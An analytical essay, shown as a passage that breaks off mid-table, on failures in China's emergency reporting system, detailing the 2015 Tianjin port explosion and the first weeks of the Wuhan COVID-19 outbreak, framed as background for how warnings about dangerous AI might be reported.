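# Information failures in China's handling of the Tianjin explosion, early COVID-19 and the Zhengzhou floods, and what they predict about reporting AI warning signs

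## How bad news is supposed to reach Beijing and the public

China's emergency reporting system is the set of laws, deadlines and duty offices meant to get news of accidents, epidemics and natural disasters from the scene to the central government in Beijing, and from the government to the public. It failed when hazardous chemicals exploded at the port of Tianjin in August 2015, when COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan in the winter of 2019–20, and when extreme rain flooded Zhengzhou in July 2021. Each time, people withheld information that could have saved lives or corrected the record, passed it on late, or did not act on it. These failures matter for artificial intelligence because Beijing would depend on Chinese AI firms and local officials for early warning that a model could cause severe harm.

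Below the State Council, China's cabinet, are provinces, cities and counties. China has more than 330 cities and 2,800 counties, according to an essay on the early COVID-19 response in The Regulatory Review. Tianjin ranks as a province and reports directly to Beijing, while Wuhan and Zhengzhou each have a provincial government above them. At every level, a Communist Party committee works alongside the government and outranks it. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Paltemaa (2024) said that a party leading group stands behind any emergency command the State Council sets up, so emergency authorities draw their power from the party.

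Chinese law sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents (Changhao, 2024). The Tianjin explosion was classed as an accident, the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan as a public health incident and the Zhengzhou floods as a natural disaster, so each had its own special rules in addition to the general Emergency Response Law of 2007. The rules for work accidents set the most exact deadlines and show most clearly how the system should work.

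### An accident report, hour by hour

Suppose a factory explosion in a county under Zhengzhou kills twelve people. The State Council's 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating work accidents (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*) sets out who must report it. Workers at the scene must tell the head of the firm at once. The head then has one hour to tell the county's work-safety regulator and any other county agency that supervises the industry. In an urgent case, the workers may report directly to those county agencies.

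The county, city and provincial regulators each have two hours to report to the regulator one level up, and each also informs the government at its own level. The provincial regulator reports to the central regulator, which was the State Administration of Work Safety until 2018, when the new Ministry of Emergency Management took over its work. The limits add up to seven hours from the moment the firm's head hears of the explosion. The central regulator and the provincial government must then inform the State Council immediately.

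Phone reports shorten this process. Under measures in force since July 2009, the *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*, a county or city regulator that learns of an accident this serious must phone the provincial regulator within an hour and send a written report afterwards. The provincial regulator has an hour to phone the central regulator, which has an hour to phone the State Council's duty office. By this route the State Council should know within four hours. The firm must also report directly to the provincial regulator within its first hour, and it may call Beijing itself.

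The report must give the time, place and course of the accident, the steps taken so far, a first estimate of losses, and the number of people dead, hurt or missing. The first report can be sketchy if fuller ones follow, at least twice a day for an accident of this size. A further report is required if the death toll changes within 30 days, or within seven days for a fire or road accident. Zhengzhou's own version of the rules, the Zhengzhou Municipal Government's *郑州市生产安全事故报告和调查处理办法* (2018), uses the duty log or telephone record to fix the time of a report, which makes it hard for an official to backdate one.

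How far the report travels, and who investigates, depends on the grade of the accident. Reaching any one of the three thresholds is enough.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Report must reach | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–2 | under 10 | under 10 million | City | County |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | Province | City |
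| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Central regulator and State Council | Province |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | Central regulator and State Council | State Council, or a department it authorises |

With twelve deaths, the imagined explosion is classed as "serious", so it is reported to Beijing but the province investigates. At 30 deaths, the central government runs the inquiry instead. A State Council investigation assigns blame and recommends punishments, and it can blame provincial leaders who would otherwise have overseen the inquiry. A local government therefore has most to gain from a lower count when the toll is just above a threshold. The regulation partly addresses this. A higher government may take over any inquiry, and may start a new one if the toll rises into a higher grade within the 30 days. Investigators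 normally have 60 days to report, which may be extended by up to 60 more.

These rules all apply after an incident, an event in which harm or a breach has already occurred. The rules for warning signs, meaning observations made before serious harm is certain or has happened, are looser. The 2009 measures cover some near misses, such as an accident that endangers ten people, forces 500 to evacuate or threatens a chemical store or a port. But a firm that conceals a near miss risks a warning and a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, while the fine for concealing an actual accident is at least a million. For dangers that have not yet produced any event, the main text is now the revised Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024). Anyone who notices abnormal conditions that could lead to an emergency must report them immediately, and a local government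 that thinks a serious emergency is likely must immediately tell the level above. The law sets no limit in hours for either duty. A separate regulation on finding and fixing hazards before they cause accidents was still a draft in January 2026, when the Ministry of Emergency Management invited comments on it in *应急管理部关于公开征求《生产安全事故隐患排查治理条例（草案征求意见稿）》意见的通知* (2026).

### Late, omitted, false and concealed reports

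Chinese rules recognise four kinds of faulty report. The current definitions come from the Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024), which replaced the 2007 penalty rules after all three disasters. Managers are fined a share of their previous year's income, and the fine rises if the faulty report delayed rescue, made the accident worse, hampered the inquiry or had a major social impact.

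| Kind of report | Definition | Fine on the firm's head | Fine on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late (迟报) | The report came after the deadline | 60–80%, rising to 100% | None specified |
| Omitted (漏报) | Through negligence, the accident or a detail such as the death toll went unreported | 40–60%, rising to 80% | None specified |
| False (谎报) | Someone deliberately misreported the time, place, cause, casualties or losses | 60–80%, rising to 100% | 1–3 million yuan, rising to 5 million |
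| Concealed (瞒报) | Someone hid the accident itself past the deadline | 60–80%, rising to 100% | 1–3 million yuan, rising to 5 million |

In the strict sense of concealment, a firm that admits an explosion but reports only half the deaths has filed a false report but has not concealed the accident. In the wider sense, concealment means deliberately withholding any fact that the law requires someone to report, including deaths. Both senses require intent, so a doctor who fails to recognise a new disease or a mayor who ignores a flood warning has not concealed anything.

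The extra fine for concealing an accident is proportionately smallest for the worst accidents. A firm responsible for one death pays 500,000 to 700,000 yuan for the accident, and at least another million if it is caught concealing it. On fines alone, hiding the death costs less only if the chance of discovery is below about a third, so for small accidents the fines may make reporting cheaper. A firm responsible for 30 deaths pays 10 to 12 million yuan for the accident and, at the basic rate, 2.5 to 3 million more if it is caught concealing it. On fines alone, hiding the deaths costs less unless the chance of discovery is at least about 80%. However, 30 deaths are far harder to hide than one, and managers also risk prosecution and firms can lose their licences.

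Officials face discipline or prosecution instead of fines. Under the 2024 law, superiors can discipline those responsible when a late, omitted, false or concealed report has consequences. Changhao highlighted a new ban on telling others to delay, falsify or conceal a report, or obstructing someone who tries to make one. In its 2021 explanation of the planned revision to legislators, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*, the State Council acknowledged that flaws in the rules on reporting and releasing information had made it slower and less accurate.

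### The official who reports may also be the official to blame

Under territorial management (属地管理), the government of the place where an emergency occurs leads the response and reports on it. The 2007 law, in the official English of the National Health Commission's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), describes a system based "chiefly" on "territorial jurisdiction". The 2024 revision keeps the principle and makes the county responsible for responding first and reporting immediately to the level above. This makes sense because most disasters are local, as Paltemaa observed, and a county government can close a road or open a shelter long before anyone arrives from Beijing.

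The problem is that Beijing may punish a mayor for the same explosion that the mayor's government must report. Under the State Council's *国务院关于特大安全事故行政责任追究的规定* (2001), the heads of local governments face punishment for very serious accidents, including chemical accidents and fires, if they neglected their duties or bear "leadership responsibility". The 2007 accident regulation does not reduce the punishment for an official who reports promptly. The 2024 law is a little more lenient, since it requires superiors to consider how an official handled the response before they decide on a punishment.

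Specialist agencies are also part of this arrangement. A county's health department employs people who can judge an outbreak, but it answers to the county government, and the essay in The Regulatory Review argues that in practice such departments cannot decide whether the public learns the truth. The national and provincial health commissions have better experts and are further removed from local governments, but they rely on reports from lower levels, which local governments can delay.

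Cadres, the officials who staff the party and the state, depend on appraisals by their superiors for promotion. In Tongliang, a district of Chongqing, the district government's *2026年全区安全生产和防灾减灾救灾工作要点* (2026) makes leaders' performance of their safety duties one reference for annual appraisal, selection and promotion. This gives local leaders a reason to care how accidents are reported, though one district's work plan does not establish how much safety counts relative to economic growth or other goals. Researchers have looked for signs that safety targets distort reported figures.

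Beijing has several ways to get information that a local government is reluctant to report. Regulators may skip a level in the reporting chain when necessary, and hospitals can report online directly to the national disease control centre. The State Council can send work groups to the scene. Anyone may report a concealed accident to a regulator's hotline, and Zhengzhou promises informants protection and a reward. But under Zhengzhou's rules, the government of the county where the accident happened may be the one that checks the tip.

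Leaders also receive internal reports that the public never sees. The best-known are *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), bulletins in which state media journalists describe problems they could not publish openly. Party and government offices also run their own channels for urgent reports. For example, the Panjin Municipal Government's *盘锦市生产安全事故信息报告制度* (2016), which sets accident-reporting rules for a city in the north-east, cites a separate notice from the city's party and government offices on "important urgent information". Central leaders may therefore know of a disaster well before any public statement, so a lack of newspaper coverage is weak evidence that they are unaware of it.

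### Who may tell the public

The rules for telling the public or foreign bodies what the authorities know (public release) differ from those for passing information to higher levels of government (upward reporting). For work accidents, the 2009 measures require regulators to publish information regularly and forbid any organisation or individual to release it without authorisation. The government that ran the inquiry, or a body it authorises, later publishes the outcome, except for what the law keeps secret. In February 2026 the emergency ministry said that full investigation reports will be made public, according to GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026).

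In 2020, China's laws conflicted over who should warn the public about an epidemic. Under the infectious disease law, the National Health Commission and the provincial health commissions issued warnings and released outbreak information. Under the Emergency Response Law, any local government from the county upwards had to issue a warning when a public health emergency was imminent. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, relied on the first rule when he told state television that a local government "only can disclose when I get authorization". According to the essay in The Regulatory Review, some Chinese experts preferred a single authoritative voice because they feared chaos if thousands of cities and counties made their own announcements, while others put speed first. The 2024 revision of the Emergency Response Law moves closer to a single voice by giving precedence to the infectious disease law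 wherever that law has a provision on a public health emergency.

The revised law requires governments to publish information about emergencies promptly, and China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) leads with this duty. The law also requires them to correct "false or incomplete" information that may affect social stability, and to manage news coverage once they have issued a warning. Katja Drinhausen of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told ThePrint that the law "further monopolises state control over information flows". Paltemaa describes past crisis communication in China as serving largely to manage opinion, and says that hiding the real casualty figures was typical. If he is right, a duty to publish will do little by itself, because the governments that must publish also decide what counts as accurate.

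### Five points at which information can fail

Between the first sign of danger and a public that knows about it, information can fail at five points:

1. **Recognising the danger.** Someone has to see that a stack of chemicals, a cluster of pneumonia cases or a rainfall forecast means that serious harm may be coming. People can fail here in complete good faith.
2. **Telling the regulator.** The firm or hospital that knows of the danger has to inform the agency that supervises it. It may keep quiet to avoid a fine or a shutdown, or because the regulator has made clear that it would rather not hear.
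3. **Telling higher government.** The regulator and the local government have to pass the news up. Territorial management does its damage here, since the sender may be reporting evidence against itself.
4. **Acting on the warning.** Officials with the power to close a site, isolate patients or stop the trains have to use it. A warning can reach all of them on time and still save nobody.
5. **Telling the public.** The authorities have to release what they know while people can still use it to protect themselves, and afterwards give a true count of the harm. This can fail even when Beijing is fully informed, and then the decision to stay silent may be Beijing's own.

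## Tianjin, August 2015: a firm that hid its hazards and regulators who let it

Late on 12 August 2015, a fire in a chemical yard at the port of Tianjin set off two explosions, the larger with the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT. They killed 165 people, left eight missing and put 798 in hospital. The yard belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, a private firm with 72 staff that packed and stored dangerous goods for shipping.

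The explosion was too large to hide, and a State Council team set out for the port in the early hours of the next morning. The more serious failures came in the two years before the fire. Ruihai did not tell regulators what it stored, and regulators who knew enough to close the yard left it open. The fullest account is the State Council's investigation report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告*, released in February 2016. The inquiry was not fully independent because the transport ministry and Tianjin's government had seats on it, although the investigators criticised both.

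### Eleven months without permission

Two men controlled Ruihai. Yu Xuewei had long experience of the dangerous-goods business, and Dong Shexuan's father had been chief of the port police. *Preventing the Preventable*, a Harvard case study (McGarry, Balsari et al., 2017), traces the firm to a dinner party in 2012. Each man registered his shares in someone else's name. Dong did so because his ownership might look bad for his father.

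To store dangerous goods in a Chinese port, a firm needs both a port operating licence and a certificate for dangerous goods. Ruihai began building its yard in March 2013 without planning permission, fire-safety review or environmental approval, and it took in its first dangerous goods that May. It did not obtain both documents until June 2015. Before then it relied on temporary approvals, and for 11 months it had none.

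| Period | Ruihai's permission to handle dangerous goods |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2013 to 11 January 2014 | Temporary approvals. Ruihai began handling flammable and toxic goods on 4 June, five weeks before officials approved it |
| 12 January to 15 April 2014 | None |
| 16 April to 16 October 2014 | Approval for a trial period, issued on 4 May and backdated |
| 17 October 2014 to 22 June 2015 | None |
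| From 23 June 2015 | Full licence and certificate |

The investigators found that Yu knew the rules well, but the proper procedure went through several departments and took a long time. He gave money, shopping cards, golf outings and meals to Li Zhigang, deputy head of the city's port and transport bureau, and to Feng Gang, who ran port management. Li then issued five approvals of a kind no other firm ever received. Dong used his father's position to influence port officials. According to McGarry and colleagues, he met the port's fire officers, handed over his files and soon had their consent.

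Even the licence Ruihai received in June 2015 was improper, because officials treated it as the renewal of a lapsed permission instead of requiring a new application. On paper, however, the firm was fully licensed when its yard caught fire seven weeks later. It had also passed a special safety inspection one week before the fire, as part of preparations for a military parade in Beijing, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*.

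Yu later defended operating for months without a licence by saying that "many other companies have continued working without a license". His claim has some support. McGarry and colleagues report that in the nationwide inspections after the explosion, more than 10,000 firms suspended production to comply with the rules by the end of September, and authorities banned or shut another 2,500. Ruihai was probably an extreme case of a common practice.

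### How the danger stayed off the record

A firm that stores large amounts of dangerous goods in a port must assess them as a "major hazard" and register them with the port regulator. Ruihai never did either. On the night of the fire it held 11,384 tonnes of dangerous goods of 111 kinds, according to the State Council. They included 680.5 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, which was 42.5 times the yard's design limit, and potassium nitrate at 53.7 times the limit. Ruihai also held 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can explode when heated. Port rules banned storing it and required containers of it to go straight on or off the ship.

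It is less clear that Ruihai deliberately hid these stocks. The fire started in a fenced section where export containers waited for customs clearance, and the investigators concluded that neither managers nor workers knew what was stored there or how much. Some forklift drivers knew little about safety beyond not smoking and fitting spark guards to vehicles. The owners knew that they lacked the required permissions, but they may have been unable to give a regulator an accurate account of their stock if asked.

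Other people did falsify the record. City plans reserved the land for logistics and ordinary warehouses, so an honest application to build a dangerous-goods store there should have failed. A subsidiary of the Tianjin Port Group, the state-owned company that ran the port, prepared Ruihai's planning application. One of the subsidiary's employees changed "dangerous goods store" (危品库) to "warehouse" (仓库) but left the original label on the attached site plan. Staff in the port group's planning department noticed the mismatch and approved the application anyway. The district planning bureau then issued a permit for "Warehouse 1" and "Warehouse 2", attached to a drawing of "Dangerous Goods Store 1" and "Dangerous Goods Store 2". Nobody from the bureau visited the site, where the yard was already operating. The rewording worked only because officials who saw the contradiction let it pass.

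The rules required one safety assessment before construction and another on completion, and forbade the same assessor to do both. Two companies that formed a single legal entity, Zhongbin Haisheng, did both for Ruihai. The investigators found that in each report the assessors deliberately hid key ways in which the yard failed to meet safety conditions, and concluded that it "basically" complied with the law.

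The investigators did not list the omissions one by one, but they found that the yard stood too close to housing, the port fire brigade's offices, an expressway and a light-rail station. The national standard for large and medium-sized chemical warehouses set a minimum distance of 1,000 metres from public buildings, transport routes and other firms. According to McGarry and colleagues, the first company that Dong asked for an environmental assessment of Ruihai's site refused because there was housing within 1,000 metres, so Yu found another company that called the site suitable. Firms can do this when they choose and pay their own assessors.

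The review centre that was supposed to catch false assessments belonged to a research institute of the transport ministry, but its staff lobbied the expert reviewers and replaced some of them. After the explosion, employees of the institute that had designed the yard altered their original drawings, which had wrongly placed ammonium nitrate and sodium cyanide in the open air.

China Youth Daily reporters, cited by McGarry and colleagues, found that officials rarely applied the 1,000-metre rule and that later guidelines listed it as merely desirable. Officials who ignored the distance may therefore have been following usual practice more than doing Ruihai a favour.

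### What the regulators already knew

Several agencies knew something was wrong. The transport bureau approved Ruihai's business knowing that it had no safety or environmental clearance. The bureau also knew that the firm had built its yard without permission. A branch of the district's work-safety agency knew that Ruihai stored hazardous chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary trading business. Inspectors at a safety station in the port's logistics park found the chemicals during a routine check but did not ask to see a licence. Managers from a port logistics company ran that station alongside their own jobs.

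Other officials could have found out. Port firefighters visited Ruihai several times but never entered the customs section where the fire later began. Customs officers kept accepting Ruihai's cargo reports during the months it had no permission to trade, and were slow to deal with broken surveillance cameras in the yard.

The investigators faulted agencies from the district to the central ministries, mostly for neglect, and gifts to two officials cannot explain so much inaction. They blamed the city's leaders for failing to notice what their subordinates were doing, which suggests that the regulators did not pass on what they knew. Any regulator who reported Ruihai to a higher level would also have had to explain why it was still open.

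The public knew even less. The transport bureau never published Ruihai's permissions, although the law required it to, and residents and a local property developer told reporters they had no idea what the yard contained. Such failures to disclose were common. McGarry and colleagues cite a survey of 31 provinces in which only Zhejiang met the rules on disclosing chemical hazards, while 25 refused to provide the information, giving security and terrorism as reasons.

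Researchers at Nankai University in Tianjin had warned in 2010 that an environmental accident in the district was highly likely in 2015 unless the authorities took strong countermeasures. In 2013 they mapped a high-risk zone very near the Ruihai site. Neither paper was about Ruihai, which did not exist in 2010 and had not opened when the researchers drew their map. The papers gave officials good reason to inspect the area closely, but officials could not have learned from them what was in Ruihai's yard.

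### From the fire to the explosions

The fire began at 22:51 in a container of nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that can ignite by itself once the liquid that keeps it damp evaporates. Workers had handled the packages roughly, the temperature that day reached 36°C, and the inside of a closed container could exceed 65°C. The police received a call at 22:52, and the first crew arrived at 22:56 from a port fire station across the road.

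The crew's commander asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, and none of them knew. Many employees had already fled, according to McGarry and colleagues. Containers blocked the fire lane, and an attempt to clear them with a crane failed. The crew sprayed water on neighbouring stacks to cool them until the heat became too great, then withdrew to the edge of the section and continued from there. The city's fire command asked the port's fire command about the situation three times. In all, 200 firefighters with 36 engines came to the scene.

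From about 23:13 the firefighters evacuated more than 100 people from Ruihai and the surrounding area. Ruihai did not warn the neighbouring firms, and the State Council found that this delayed their workers' escape and raised the number of casualties. Meanwhile the flames spread to containers of ammonium nitrate. The first explosion came at 23:34:06, a little over 42 minutes after the fire began, and a second, much larger one followed 31 seconds later.

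A correct answer from Ruihai's staff might have saved many lives. Of the 165 dead, 99 were firefighters and 11 were police officers. A commander who learned at 22:56 that hundreds of tonnes of ammonium nitrate were close to the fire would have had more than half an hour to pull everyone back. The investigators were more cautious, finding that some of the first measures were poorly targeted and less effective because responders did not know what chemicals were involved. McGarry and colleagues also cite an article in *Process Safety Progress*, according to which the explosion might never have happened if the fire lane had been clear.

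Early press accounts blamed the crews for spraying water on calcium carbide, which gives off a flammable gas when wet. A national fire official, Lei Jinde, replied that the firefighters had known there was some calcium carbide on the site, but nobody seemed to know how much or where. The investigators traced the explosions to heated ammonium nitrate. Their list of 111 goods does not include calcium carbide, so the crews may have been wrong to think it was there.

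After the explosions, the authorities took days to establish what had been in the yard, because the blast had destroyed Ruihai's records. The firm's deputy general manager could name some of the chemicals, but the authorities learned of the sodium cyanide when a producer in Hebei province came forward and said it had stored 700 tonnes there.

Customs had records of some of the chemicals before the fire. The investigators reconstructed the contents of the customs section mainly from data in the customs computer system as of 16:00 that day. The firefighters could not use this data because China had no shared system for agencies to look up hazardous chemicals. The investigators had to take the figure for ammonium nitrate from police interviews, which suggests that customs had no reliable entry for it. If the commander had called customs that night, he might have learned about the 360 tonnes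 of cyanide but not about the ammonium nitrate that exploded.

### Press conferences and deleted posts

Residents began sharing news of the fire before the first explosion. China Media Project (2015), which studies Chinese journalism, found a post with pictures of the fire at 23:29. The internet company Tencent published a headline at 23:49. The Tianjin police posted their first statement at 02:44, and the city held its first press conference 18 hours after the explosion, according to the South China Morning Post.

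At that press conference, a reporter asked how far from homes a firm must keep dangerous materials. The city's environmental protection chief said that there was "a standard limit" and trailed off, and state television cut back to the studio, as ChinaFile's *4 Questions Chinese Want Answered After Deadly Tianjin Blast* describes. Broadcasters also cut away from later press conferences whenever questions began. By the early hours of 15 August, officials had held three press conferences without saying which chemicals were in the yard. On 16 August, the city's deputy publicity chief could not tell a reporter from the magazine Caixin who was leading the rescue. According to the State Council's report, it was the mayor, Huang Xingguo.

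Officials also controlled what others could publish. On 13 August the authorities told the media to republish only reports from Xinhua and two other official outlets, according to the International Federation of Journalists' *Journalists and media restricted following deadly explosion in China*. Police made four reporters from one Beijing newspaper leave the area and deleted their pictures. On 17 August the authorities also ordered the media to withdraw their reporters from Tianjin.

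The national internet regulator acted against 50 websites, closing 18 permanently, and against more than 360 social media accounts. Some of the claims it punished were false or had no basis, such as a report that at least 1,000 people had died. China Daily's *Social media penalized for rumors* (2015) records that the regulator also suspended the Zhengzhou Evening News's account for a week because it had reported that Tianjin's government faced a reshuffle.

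At least one supposed rumour was close to the truth. The University of Sydney's *Tianjin disaster takes social news sharing to new levels in China* (2015) lists, among the rumours circulating at the time, a claim that sodium cyanide was leaking into the city's sewage. The State Council later found that most of the chemically contaminated water had run into the underground pipes around the site, and that cyanide was the main pollutant in nearby waters. Officials had good reason to correct exaggerated claims about a poison, but by suppressing claims before they had the facts, they risked suppressing accurate warnings too.

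### What Chinese reporters uncovered

Many journalists ignored the orders. One told China Media Project that restrictions were sure to come, so reporters should "let the bans race against the truth". GIJN's *Chinese Media Investigate Deadly Explosion in Tianjin* describes how reporters worked largely from material that officials could have checked before the fire, including company registrations, satellite maps and notices about environmental approval. Within about a week they had published much of what the State Council confirmed six months later.

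| Subject | What Chinese media reported in August 2015 | What the State Council found in February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A hidden shareholder was the son of the port's former police chief (Caijing, 16 August) | Dong was one of two men in control, and used his father's connections |
| Distance from homes | Three high-rise complexes stood less than a kilometre away (Netease, 13 August) | The yard was too close to housing, public buildings and transport |
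| Public consultation | An environmental assessment claimed 100% support from 128 replies, but residents said that nobody had asked them (Beijing News) | Ruihai had supplied false public opinions |
| Sodium cyanide | As much as 700 tonnes, against 10 tonnes in the environmental assessment (Southern Metropolis Daily, 15 August) | 680.5 tonnes, against a design limit of 16 |
| Firefighters | Crews went in without knowing what chemicals were there (Southern Weekly, 13 August) | Staff at the scene could not say what was burning |

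Censors removed some of this work, including the Southern Weekly article, but much of it stayed online. Qian Gang, the director of China Media Project, attributed this partly to Tianjin being close to Beijing, where the media are concentrated. So many reporters arrived so quickly that the local government could not control them. He also noted that the search for culprits suited the central leadership. On 14 August, Premier Li Keqiang publicly called for information to be released openly, which he had not done after a fatal stampede in Shanghai or the sinking of a cruise ship earlier that year. Because the reporters had some political protection, their success is weak evidence that the Chinese press could expose a danger that central leaders wanted to keep quiet.

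### A rising death toll, but no finding of a false one

The official death toll rose from 50 on 13 August to 114 on 17 August. JURIST's *China arrests 12 in Tianjin explosion* (2015) reported 139 deaths late in the month, when the authorities arrested 12 people. By mid-September the toll had reached its final figures of 165 dead and eight missing. The rising toll and the censorship made it easy to suspect that officials were releasing the true number in stages.

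The State Council's investigators did not find that anyone had falsified, concealed or understated the toll. They wrote that the city's release of information and response to public opinion had not been "timely and effective" enough, and later that the release of information had for a time been badly organised. They did not criticise the censorship, and counted "guiding public opinion" among the things the central government's team had done well.

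The lack of such a finding does not prove that the count was honest, because Tianjin's government had a seat on the inquiry. The numbers officials gave at the time are better evidence. The South China Morning Post's *China In 3 Minutes* for 17 August reported 112 bodies found and 95 people missing, a total of 207. That is more than the final total of 173, probably because some of the missing were among the unidentified bodies. Within five days, then, officials had published figures that did not understate the scale of the loss. They also had little to gain from a lower count, because the toll had passed 30, the threshold for the highest accident grade, on the first day.

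The treatment of the port's own firefighters gives the strongest grounds for suspicion. Most of them were contract workers, many from poor rural families, and they made up the largest group of victims. The first published list of firefighters left out more than 50 of them, according to an interview carried by the American radio station WFDD. On 15 August relatives pounded on the doors of a press conference, shouting that they could not reach their sons and husbands. Tianjin's fire chief said he had no information about these men because he did not command them.

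That answer was partly true, because the port brigade came mainly under the transport ministry's police rather than the city. But it does not explain why the city failed to bring port officials to the press conferences, as reporters had asked. By 17 August, the city was reporting 23 of these firefighters dead and 56 missing, according to ChinaFile, a total of 79 compared with a final count of 75 dead and five missing. Officials left the men out of the public figures for days, which was a serious failure to inform the public, but included them in the final toll.

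### Who was punished

On 18 August, party investigators announced an inquiry into Yang Dongliang, the head of the national work-safety regulator and a former vice-mayor of Tianjin. Three days earlier, according to China Media Project, he had taken charge of the investigation into the explosion.

In November 2016, courts in Tianjin sent 49 people to prison. Twenty-four worked for Ruihai or companies that had helped it, and 25 were officials, according to China Daily's *China jails 49 for catastrophic Tianjin warehouse blasts* (2016). Yu received a suspended death sentence, which courts usually commute to life in prison. Business Standard (2016) reported terms of 15 years to life for five other people at Ruihai, including its deputy chairman and its general manager. Eleven people involved in the assessments also went to prison. The officials received three to seven years for dereliction of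 duty, abuse of power and taking bribes.

The State Council's investigators recommended milder measures for another 122 people, from criticism to dismissal. Five held ministerial or provincial rank, and the harshest penalty proposed for them was a lower civil-service grade for one of Tianjin's vice-mayors. The investigators recommended public criticism of the city's party committee and government, but no individual penalty for the mayor. They did not recommend punishing anyone for the press conferences or the delay in naming the port firefighters, though one transport official received a recorded demerit for failing to publish Ruihai's licence.

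The investigators also proposed a national database of hazardous chemicals, open to firefighters as well as regulators, and a rule that firms' major hazards be made public. But in July 2016, five months after the report came out, the environment ministry lifted a regulation that had required public notification of chemicals, according to McGarry and colleagues.

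## Wuhan, December 2019 to 19 January 2020: why hospital reports did not raise the alarm

Doctors in Wuhan knew far more about the danger they faced than the firefighters at Tianjin, where nobody in the yard could say what was burning. On 27 December 2019, a laboratory told a Wuhan hospital that a patient had a new coronavirus, similar to the one that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). By 30 December, local disease control offices had counted 25 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Yet the national disease control centre in Beijing learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online, and the public did not hear until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The central government sealed off the city of 11 million on 23 January.

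Local leaders had been slow to report SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002–03. China then built a national computer network meant to let hospitals inform Beijing without waiting for local leaders.

### How the direct reporting system was meant to work

Before the direct reporting system opened on 1 January 2004, disease reports went up one level of government at a time, once a month. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes how the new system works. Doctors cannot log in, so a doctor who diagnoses a listed disease tells the hospital's public health office, which enters the case. The system automatically alerts the district's disease control centre and adds the record to a national database that health authorities at every level can read, including the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing.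 A team there watches the reports day and night, as the political scientist Dali Yang explained in *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020).

The system had helped against bird flu in 2013, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald. In March 2019, China CDC's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

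The reporting system was poorly suited to a disease without a name. Hospitals had to file it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). To qualify, a patient needed a fever of 38°C or more, lung images consistent with pneumonia, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* lists a fifth condition, that no other diagnosis could explain the illness. Doctors decided for themselves which tests to run before ruling out other diagnoses. The entry recorded the patient's age, sex, location and occupation, the dates of the illness and who had reported it.

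These conditions caused delays, and winter made them harder to apply. In the week from 2 December 2019, Hubei, the province around Wuhan, recorded about 20 times as many influenza cases as in the same week of 2018, according to leaked provincial files described in CNN's *The Wuhan files*. Doctors treating many flu patients had little reason to suspect that any one of them had a new virus.

Reports of an unknown disease also took a less direct route than reports of a known one. At least until 2013, expert committees at county, city and provincial level had to consider a case of unexplained pneumonia before China CDC joined any response, according to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*. Clusters were supposed to get China CDC's attention faster, because more than five such cases in one area would automatically trigger a check by the agency,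 according to Liu's *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (2021).

Doctors rarely used the unexplained pneumonia category. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* examined 2,619 admissions for acute respiratory infections at two Chinese hospitals over three months of 2016. It found 335 patients who met the definition of unexplained pneumonia, none of whom the hospitals had reported. When asked why, 76% of clinicians said they had not known of the system, and 53% said they did not understand the definition. Even without political pressure, Wuhan's hospitals would therefore probably not have reported their first few patients.

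By 27 December, doctors had recognised the danger and told their superiors, so that excuse no longer applies. From then on, weaknesses in the rules mattered more. Under a 2015 national standard, hospitals were supposed to enter unknown infectious diseases in the reporting system within two hours, but the standard was not legally binding. Lv and colleagues point out that the infectious disease law punishes concealment and delay, but no rule punishes a hospital for reporting by another route. China CDC had no authority over hospitals or local disease control centres. According to The Regulatory Review, the head of a hospital had to approve each report. Hospital heads answered to the city's health commission, which answered to the city government. Local government could therefore instruct the people on whom the reporting system depended, even though the system was designed to bypass it.

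### Seven patients and three laboratories

Zhang Jixian ran the respiratory department of a hospital near the Huanan seafood market. On 27 December she told her hospital about three patients with unexplained pneumonia. The hospital informed the district disease control centre, and the city's centre investigated and tested the three patients the same day. On 29 December the hospital reported four more patients, all from the market, and that night the city moved the patients to Jinyintan, its hospital for infectious diseases. This account comes from an official inquiry published by Xinhua (2020), which gives the most exact timings for late December.

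Reports thus reached the city level quickly. But Lv and colleagues found that the hospitals phoned their cases in to local disease control centres instead of entering them in the national system.

Meanwhile, doctors had sent samples to commercial laboratories. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports the results.

| Laboratory | Patient or sample | Result | Who learned of it |
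|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals, Guangzhou | Deliveryman aged 65 who worked at the market; sample taken 24 December | 27 December: a new coronavirus similar to SARS | Wuhan Central Hospital, by phone; a national medical academy in Beijing; later, disease control officials in Wuhan |
| BGI, a large genomics firm | Sample from a Wuhan hospital, received 26 December | 29 December: a new coronavirus, about 80% similar to the SARS virus | The city's health commission had results from two further samples by about 1 January |
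| CapitalBio Medlab, Beijing | Man aged 41 with no link to the market, admitted 27 December | By 30 December: SARS, a false positive | Wuhan Central Hospital |

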